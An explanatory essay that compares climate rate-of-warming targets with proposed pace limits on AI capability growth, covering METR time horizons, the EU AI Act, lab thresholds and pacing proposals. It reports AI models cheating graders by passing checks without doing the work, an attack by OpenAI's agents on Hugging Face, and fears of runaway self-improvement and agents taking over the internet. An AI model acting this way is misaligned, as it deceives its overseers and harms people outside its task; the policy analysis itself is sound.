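In 2009, when the first carbon budgets appeared, *Curbing emissions: cap and rate* by Kallbekken and colleagues proposed bringing back a limit on the rate of warming, alongside a limit on total emissions. A carbon budget does not specify when countries emit, so the rate limit would guide policy in the near term. The Dutch researchers had made much the same case for early cuts in the 1990s.

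Bowerman, Frame and colleagues (2011), in *Cumulative carbon emissions, emissions floors and short-term rates of warming*, used a simple model of the climate and carbon cycle to calculate the warming from 395 possible emission paths. The highest temperature depended almost entirely on total emissions, as the carbon budget studies had found, while the fastest rate of warming depended on the highest annual emissions. Each extra billion tonnes of carbon a year at the peak added 0.016°C per decade to the fastest rate, and a peak of 11.5 billion tonnes a year gave 0.2°C per decade.

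Governments could therefore control both the amount and the speed of warming from carbon dioxide by limiting total emissions and peak annual emissions. This removes a practical objection to rate targets, that a clear temperature trend takes decades to emerge, because countries can measure their emissions every year.

But the team's results also suggest that the second limit, on the rate of warming, may be redundant. In every path that kept total emissions below 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 2°C of warming, and cut emissions by less than 4% a year, carbon dioxide warmed the world by less than 0.2°C per decade. Meeting the budget without very steep cuts would therefore also have met the WBGU's original rate limit. It would not have met the AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade, which, by the same relationship between emissions and warming, requires annual emissions to stay below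 about 5 billion tonnes of carbon. Bowerman and colleagues warned that other pollutants would considerably widen the range of warming rates.

### Methane and other short-lived pollutants

Methane breaks down in the air after roughly a decade, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates for centuries. If annual emissions of methane stay constant, its concentration levels off, and if they fall, its concentration soon falls too. Cutting methane therefore slows warming quickly, but such cuts don't fit easily into a budget that adds up emissions over centuries. A target for the rate of warming could cover both gases, and Bowerman and colleagues saw adding short-lived pollutants to such a target as a natural extension of their approach.

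Suppose methane cuts leave the world 0.2°C cooler after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, which slows warming by 0.1°C per decade over that period. To slow warming by the same amount through carbon dioxide cuts, countries would need to reduce emissions by about 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, more than half of what they now emit.

However, cutting methane slows warming only once. After the methane concentration settles at its new level, carbon dioxide again determines the rate of warming. A government that cut methane to keep burning coal could meet a rate target for twenty years and leave a warmer world afterwards, so methane cuts are useful alongside carbon dioxide cuts but a poor substitute for them.

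Some short-lived pollutants cool the planet. Sulphate particles from coal and ship fuel reflect sunlight, and cleaning them up saves lives but temporarily speeds up warming. Under a strict target for the rate of warming, governments would have a reason to delay clean-air measures unless they cut methane at the same time.

### When a separate rate limit would change policy

A rate limit made a large difference to the Dutch emissions corridors of the 1990s because the world was then far from 2°C, but by 2012 the 2°C limit left much less room for emissions. In *The link between a global 2 °C warming threshold and emissions*, Huntingford, Lowe and colleagues (2012) found that emissions in 2020 and 2050 would have to stay within a narrow range to give a better than even chance of staying below 2°C. Countries near the top of the range in 2020 would have to cut faster later. The paper also cites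 a 2007 study by Kallbekken and Rive, which found that delaying cuts by 20 years would require emissions to fall 5 to 11 times as fast to keep warming to the same level.

By a rough calculation, staying below 2°C allows another 0.63°C of warming, or about 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if other gases add no warming. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions can fall by at most 4% a year, the decline will release 1,000 billion tonnes of that, so countries could keep emitting at the present level for about ten years before starting to cut. If they can manage only 3% a year, they have less than two years.

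A rate limit would prevent that ten-year delay only if it were set low enough. By Bowerman and colleagues' relationship, present emissions of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year cause 0.19°C of carbon dioxide warming per decade. A limit of 0.2°C per decade on that warming would therefore allow the delay, while a limit of 0.15°C would require an immediate emissions cut of over 20%.

Total human-induced warming, at 0.27°C per decade, is already above both numbers. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.27°C probably comes from methane, other greenhouse gases and the decline in reflective pollution. If governments today adopted a limit of 0.2°C per decade for all human-induced warming, they could meet it soonest by cutting methane. Meeting a strict carbon budget already involves most of the carbon dioxide cuts that a rate limit would require, so the limit would make the most difference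 for the short-lived pollutants that the budget leaves out.

### Overshooting 1.5°C

This argument assumes that governments treat the level as a ceiling, which is no longer possible for 1.5°C. The Indian Express' *UNEP says 1.5°C 'overshoot' is now unavoidable* reports that *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, projects that temperatures will peak at about 1.8°C even in an optimistic scenario. UNEP wants countries to keep 1.5°C as a goal by limiting the peak and then bringing temperatures back down, though some of the damage will last even if they succeed.

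Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes the path with the least overshoot in UNEP's next *Emissions Gap Report*. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. The temperature would then probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if countries fully carry out their latest pledges, emissions will fall by only 11 to 15% by 2035.

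On the path with the least overshoot, the world would warm by an average of about 0.13 to 0.17°C per decade until 2050. That is roughly half the present rate, so a serious attempt to limit the overshoot would slow the warming without a separate rate target. If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100. This would be an average of 0.19°C per decade, which a limit of 0.2°C per decade would permit if measured over the whole period. Both averages are later calculations that start from 1.37°C in 2025.

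Delay also raises the peak temperature. Mail & Guardian reports that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to the peak. To return to 1.5°C, countries would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is uncertain whether they can remove that much. Limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade would force earlier cuts and so lower the peak, but it would not require the temperature to fall afterwards.

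Overshoot therefore strengthens the case for a second target alongside 1.5°C, but not necessarily for a limit on the rate of warming. The risks UNEP describes grow with the peak temperature and the time spent above 1.5°C. A maximum peak temperature and a date for returning to 1.5°C would limit both more directly than a maximum rate of warming.

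## Calculating a tolerable rate for AI capability growth

A tree species falls behind when the climate it needs moves faster than the species can spread. The institutions that make rules for AI can fall behind in a similar way. They write a law or a company safety policy for the AI systems they have in mind, but developers release more capable systems before the next version is finished. We can adapt the formula for a species' critical rate to estimate how fast AI capability could grow without leaving the rules permanently behind.

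Others have made the comparison in general terms. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) attributes some ecosystem damage to ecosystems' limited ability to keep up with human-caused change, rather than to any given temperature. It draws some analogy with people who must adapt to ever faster innovation, and suggests a pace that people can adapt to and institutions can prepare for.

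*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeated cycle, much like those used for climate change. Society identifies and assesses AI risks, works out possible responses, then carries them out and measures their effects. If each cycle takes five years, society will always be responding to AI systems that are five years old.

### An earlier proposal of one doubling in 18 months

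*Basic argument*, a LessWrong forum post written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, comes closest to a published version of the calculation. It assumes an "adaptive limit", the highest rate at which the economy can adjust to new technology. Growth beyond that limit would add risks such as unemployment and fraud without any extra benefit.

The post estimates that society would need five to ten years to adjust to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It calls this a "rough intuition" and supports it with the length of university degrees and the time between job changes and between elections. The post proposes limiting growth in the computing power used to train the largest models to 58% a year, or one doubling every 18 months. Under that limit, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in March 2029.

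The limit of one doubling of training compute every 18 months came from Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch AI, in private correspondence. It does not follow from the five to ten years allowed for society to adjust. At that pace, training compute grows tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so the proposal implies that society can absorb that much growth in one round of adjustment. The post gives no argument for this, just as the limit of 0.1°C per decade lacked an argument that ecosystems could adapt to that much warming.

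Commenters objected that companies don't adopt every generation of a technology in turn. A firm that started using AI in 2024 would go straight to the newest model, just as some developing countries skipped landlines, so adjusting to GPT-4 might take no longer than adjusting to GPT-3.5. One reply was that moving many workers to new jobs within months does more harm than spreading the same change over years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also calls it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed, and gives the China Shock, the rapid loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports, as a possible example.

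If the commenters are right, the size of the total change matters more than the number of steps, which favours limiting the level of capability, whereas the reply supports limiting its rate of growth. Nobody has measured how much of the harm comes from the size of the change and how much from its rate.

### The calculation for the EU AI Act

The calculation below is an illustration that carries the ecological formula over to institutions. It matches the quantities as follows.

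| Ecology | AI |
|---|---|
| Rate of warming | Growth of AI capability |
| How fast a species migrates | How long an institution takes to revise its rules |
| Displacement a species can tolerate | Growth a rule can absorb before it fails |

The tolerable rate is then

tolerable rate = absorbable growth / revision time

Calculating a tolerable rate requires a measure of AI capability, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a widely used one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI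 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months.

We can take the revision time from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2026. That took about 5.3 years, or 63 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 16 times in that period and becomes about 65,000 times as long.

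Suppose a rule still works after three doublings, when models can handle tasks eight times as long, but fails after that. The tolerable rate is

3 doublings / 63 months = 1 doubling in 21 months

AI capability would then be growing at about five times the tolerable rate. If the institution could revise its rules every year, the tolerable rate would be three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months, and growth at the present pace would be just tolerable.

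The figure of 16 doublings comes from applying today's pace to the whole period, and the real number was probably lower. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5. Newer models have reached about a work week, which is roughly 12 doublings since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The lower count does not change the tolerable rate, which depends only on the revision time and the absorbable growth.

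The 5.3 years is also how long Europe took to write a new law and bring it into force. Amending an existing law may be quicker, and some parts of the Act can be changed without a full legislative procedure.

### How much growth a rule can absorb

No measurement supports the figure of three doublings. The next table shows how much the result depends on it. Each entry is the shortest tolerable time for one doubling.

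| Revision time | Rule absorbs 1 doubling | Rule absorbs 3 doublings | Rule absorbs 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 months (AI Act) | 63 months | 21 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The fastest tolerable rate in the table is more than 30 times the slowest. Depending on the entry, present growth is between half and 16 times the tolerable rate.

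Ecologists could at least measure how far a species must move for each degree of warming. To measure how much AI capabilities can grow before a rule stops working, researchers would have to follow many rules as AI improved and record when each one failed. This would be hard to do in time. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026), which is about teaching, warns that findings about particular AI tools may be out of date before researchers can publish them.

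Rules can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the number of doublings. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can now improve a model by using more computation while it answers. A model could therefore become much more capable while staying below the threshold. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their products cause might stay useful for many more doublings, because it does not depend on how developers build their models.

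The formula also assumes that the rule suits the AI systems that exist at the start of the period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that safeguards that improve as fast as AI can still be inadequate if they were too weak to begin with. A rule that can absorb three doublings but is already two behind has room for only one more. With the AI Act's revision time, this lowers the tolerable rate until the next revision from one doubling in 21 months to one in 63 months.

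### How well METR can measure growth

In November 2026, METR published new results on much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the report, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the growth rate is almost six times the illustrative limit of one doubling in 21 months. The title of METR's own account (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

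The difficulty was already clear in METR's older results. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and the best models had begun to solve even the hardest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, so the uncertainty about a single model was larger than all the growth that the rule in the example can absorb. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older set of tasks.

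The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR’s results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn’t change the doubling time, just as the choice of baseline doesn’t change warming per decade. Natural swings make the rate of global warming harder to measure than the temperature, so in this respect a rate target suits AI growth better than it suits warming.

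The doubling time could still be wrong if the errors grow with task length. For example, METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the results show little about AI's wider effects because the tasks are too unrealistic and the people who tried them were too few and unrepresentative.

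How METR scores cheating matters too. Software usually decides whether a model has completed a task, and a model can sometimes satisfy that software without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 60% of ten-hour tasks, but the reviewers reject a third of those passes as cheating. Its success rate falls to 40%. If success drops by ten percentage points each time tasks double in length, the model's horizon falls from 20 hours to 5, a loss of two doublings. (The numbers are invented to show the size of the effect.)

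### Other measures of growth

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The 50% horizon on this work is probably still below four hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks.

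A standard success curve through the two figures for each month suggests that the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives a doubling time of about 19 months. This is a rough later calculation from four numbers, and 80% success is well outside their range. Growth would be four times faster than the illustrative limit at 50% success, but only slightly above it at 80%.

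Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar speeds. Part of the difference may come from changes in the work people give agents. OpenAI warned that employees may have assigned different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the OpenAI figures.

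Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the Russian article, Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI estimates that an internal version of it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

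Some of the best evidence on recent AI capability growth is not public. From August to October 2026, METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

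Climate researchers could correct the global temperature record because they had the underlying data. Outsiders lack the data to correct the Anthropic estimate, so a regulator enforcing a rate target would need its own access to developers' results.

### Warnings from the forest studies

Pollen maps may have overstated how fast some trees spread by misplacing their starting points, and counting the AI Act's timetable from its formal proposal could similarly overstate how fast Europe can regulate. The Commission had already published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. Counted from then, the process took almost 6.5 years, which lowers the tolerable rate to one doubling every 26 months.

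The 5.3-year revision time comes from one law, so it is no more reliable than a migration rate taken from one species, and other dates make the institution look faster. The Act became law in August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal, which would give a tolerable rate of one doubling every 13 months. Lawmakers added specific rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations, so those rules took less than 5.3 years.

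In the IMAGE simulations, grassland could establish itself within 20 years, while forests needed much longer. Institutions' adaptation times differ at least as much. A company can rewrite its safety policy in months, whereas a parliament may need years. If the company's policy and the AI Act can each absorb three doublings of AI capability, a company that needs six months could keep up with one doubling every two months, ten times the rate that the AI Act's timetable allows. Setting a single limit on AI growth would therefore require deciding which institutions have to keep up.

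AI capability grows unevenly as well. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A rule about AI in hacking might become outdated while one about AI in teaching still worked.

The damage in those simulations rose gradually with the rate of warming, and the number of rules that fail probably rises gradually with the rate of AI capability growth. In a hypothetical set of ten rules, the most fragile can absorb one doubling, the next two, and so on up to ten, and each rule takes 63 months to revise. At one doubling every 21 months, two rules would fail before their revisions were ready. Five would fail at one doubling a year, seven at one every eight months, and all ten at the present pace.

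The even spread is an assumption, but the number of failures rises in steps for any mix of fragile and sturdy rules. A limit of one doubling in 21 months would not separate safe from dangerous growth. A government that chose it would accept some outdated rules, much as one that limits warming to 0.1°C per decade accepts some degraded forest.

### Institutions can plan and speed up

Unlike trees, which can't migrate in anticipation of a warmer climate, institutions can act on forecasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that they can restrict dangerous uses before harm becomes widespread, and cites the standards and regulators that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine have developed to manage hazards. If lawmakers correctly predicted what AI would be able to do in five years and wrote rules for it, even a five-year procedure would be fast enough. The formula leaves out this foresight,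 so it describes an institution that only reacts to what has already happened.

Institutions can also shorten the procedure. Cutting the revision time from 63 to 12 months raises the tolerable rate as much as if every rule could absorb five times as much growth. The AI Act already allows the Commission to amend the computing threshold for systemic risk without proposing a new law. A crisis can also speed up a company's response. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) grew by 77% between January and September 2026. This growth accelerated after the company responded to a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Species cannot increase their migration effort in this way, though more work does not guarantee better safeguards.

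AI could help institutions keep up, for example by drafting rules or searching for weaknesses in them, but it is uncertain whether AI helps them as much as it helps developers. According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI use caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic but considered that share very uncertain.

AI models have done less well at work closer to a regulator's. METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. If AI remains better at tasks with checkable answers than at those that need judgement, it may speed up AI development more than the revision of rules. The tolerable rate of growth would then rise more slowly than the actual rate.

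People are not exposed to a new capability as soon as a developer creates it, either. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can spread. For a law on AI in hiring, the relevant rate may be how quickly employers adopt AI, which the growth in METR's horizon could greatly overstate.

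Exposure grows much faster inside the companies that build AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Safety rules for a developer's own research may therefore have to keep pace with capability itself, just as some ecosystems have to keep up with local warming that is much faster than the global average.

### No unit like the degree

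A degree of warming is the same amount of heat whether the world starts at 14°C or 15°C, and ecologists can convert it into the number of kilometres that climate zones shift. AI capability has no comparable unit. Recent progress looks like a steady 14 points a year on the Epoch index but like exponential growth on METR's scale. Three doublings on METR's scale and 14 points on Epoch's both describe about a year of recent progress, but they may describe different amounts of progress in the future.

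Doublings of the time horizon do not all represent the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit of one doubling in 21 months would have restricted real progress far more between 3 and 30 minutes, where each doubling represented a smaller improvement.

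METR has also tried measuring capability in money. Its expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which spending on an AI system or on human researchers yields the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and found horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars have a clearer meaning than index points, but the result applies to one contest and would change with the price of computing power even if the models stayed the same.

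*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another measure for pacing AI. OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Developers can calculate it precisely, without human testers or judgements about cheating. But the result depends on which text they use, and a small improvement in prediction could bring either a minor gain in ability or one that makes an existing rule useless. Regulators would need to know which to expect before they could set a limit on perplexity that keeps capability growth within what their rules can absorb.

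## Pace limits and capability thresholds in AI policy

Capability thresholds in AI policy resemble level targets in climate policy. They are levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires specified safeguards. Pace limits restrict how fast capability may grow, which makes them similar to climate rate targets. Leading AI companies have used thresholds for years, and in 2026 some of their leaders began asking for pace limits.

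### What happens at a threshold

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create new ones, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

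OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing Astra two days later, but reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The step from High to Critical took about seven months, though OpenAI's framework would have allowed it in seven weeks if the safeguards had been ready.

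Thresholds can still slow a developer, because safeguards take time to build. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it expanded its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But the length of the delay depends on how fast the company can prepare, and lawmakers and the public may need more time.

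One of OpenAI's thresholds measures speed. Under the 2025 framework, self-improvement becomes Critical if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could afterwards continue at the same speed, so even this threshold does not limit pace.

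Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Version 3, a February 2026 rewrite, relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and published reports about the risks of its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

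### Requests for a slower pace

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI suggested that developers could agree to limit growth in the most advanced capabilities "to a certain rate per year", but it did not specify the rate.

The idea returned in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that automated AI research might improve AI faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The letter doesn't give a rate or a method for deriving one.

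The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people with very different views could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

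In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
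- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei also raised the possibility of a speed limit on AI self-improvement, but gives no figure for it.

Amodei did say how much time he hoped to gain: "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. To convert that into a rate, we need to know when they would otherwise get there. If it would take two years, gaining one year means slowing growth by a third, and gaining two means halving it. If it would take only six months, gaining one year means slowing growth by two-thirds. (This is a later calculation. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.)

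Supporters of pacing also disagree about who needs the extra time. Amodei's main concern was safety research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These aims could lead to very different limits, just as a warming limit set to protect birches would differ from one set to protect beeches.

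### A waiting period between models

Amodei gave his first figures for a limit on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

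The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei thought even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Neither that article nor Parekh's (2026) newsletter on the same proposal gives a calculation behind the 60 to 90 days.

We can estimate the effect of such a wait. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

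lost progress = w × (1 − 1/s)

measured in days of work with the new model.

| Waiting period | New model 10% faster | New model twice as fast | New model five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 45 days | 72 days |

The wait thus has little effect on ordinary progress but becomes stricter the more each model speeds up research. That suits Amodei's aim of preventing runaway self-improvement, which he compares to using control rods in a nuclear reactor, but it makes the wait a weak way to slow AI development in general.

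The mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, but only if researchers made no progress with older models in the meantime.

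Anthropic also took some costlier steps, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. It used the delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. These steps partly answer the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had dismissed Anthropic's June call for a slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. However, Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

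### Perplexity as a level target

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the log-perplexity of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

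He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He doesn't specify the limit, but he suggests one possible milestone, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't settle the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

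Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, and that these could change as safety techniques improve. Such limits would also affect the pace of AI development, because capability could not rise past them if safety research stalled. The climate convention's time-frame clause similarly ties the pace of warming to how fast ecosystems adapt.

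Perplexity would have missed much of the recent progress in AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training and through reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the published figures, because OpenAI measured them on its internal code (凤凰网, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026).

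### Whether compute could serve as a carbon budget

The closest counterpart in AI to a carbon budget would be a limit on the total computing power, or compute, that developers may use for training.

Warming depends on total emissions, while a model's ability depends mostly on its own training. If ten companies each use a tenth of the training budget, none of them will produce a model as capable as one company would with all of it. A limit on each model's training would therefore make more sense than a limit on the worldwide total.

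Algorithmic progress weakens both kinds of compute limit. As researchers find better training methods, they need less compute to reach the same ability. What matters is effective compute:

effective compute = compute used × efficiency of the methods

Suppose the compute needed to train a given model halves every year. After five years, a company that stayed within a fixed compute limit could train a model that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. A carbon budget would have the same problem if the warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide doubled every year.

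The forum post proposed one doubling of training compute every 18 months. With efficiency also doubling every year, effective compute would double every seven months. To limit effective compute to one doubling every 18 months, developers would have to halve their training compute every three years.

A regulator could lower the compute limit as methods become more efficient, but it would need to know how efficient the newest methods are, and companies have good reason to keep that secret. AI may also make efficiency grow faster. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in the first stage of training as soon as 2027. A compute limit would then restrain progress much less, just when the pace was hardest to control.

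Compute is still useful for enforcement, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI argued in 2023 that tracking both could help make an international inspection authority workable. Inspectors could identify the training runs that need testing by how much compute they use, and then base any limit on what the models can do.

### Obstacles shared with the climate rate target

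The world was already exceeding the AGGG's limit when the group published it. A strict pace limit for AI would also be exceeded from the start, because the time horizon METR measures is growing about five times as fast as the limit in the AI Act example.

AI developers could slow down much sooner than governments can slow warming. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, so a government that cuts emissions still has to deal with past ones. A company can stop a training run the same day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training this year. For AI, the obstacles are the cost to the company and its fear that rivals will continue.

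Short-run noise is also less of a problem if the limit is a waiting period, because evaluators count days instead of calculating a trend. But they would have to judge which models are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A developer could avoid the wait by presenting a large improvement as several small updates.

The lack of an agreed instrument is at least as serious for AI as it was for climate. The July letter acknowledged that the tools for pacing did not exist. In November, the head of Anthropic asked for a limit measured in days between models, and the head of OpenAI asked for one measured in perplexity. Climate negotiators disagreed about how much to cut, but they could express the cuts in tonnes of carbon.

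Limits on capability levels again look easier to negotiate than limits on pace, since companies already have thresholds and OpenAI's new proposals are largely for more of them. Amodei's five principles for legislation also include thresholds that would block training or deployment unless safety improved to match. But AI has no focal point like 2°C, and the companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves when a model has reached them. Pace limits also have more powerful supporters than the AGGG's warming rate limit had. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September.

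### Objections to slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei also takes that risk seriously, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside any slowdown. He estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most. Delaying American companies by 12 to 18 months could therefore erase that lead, unless China slowed down too.

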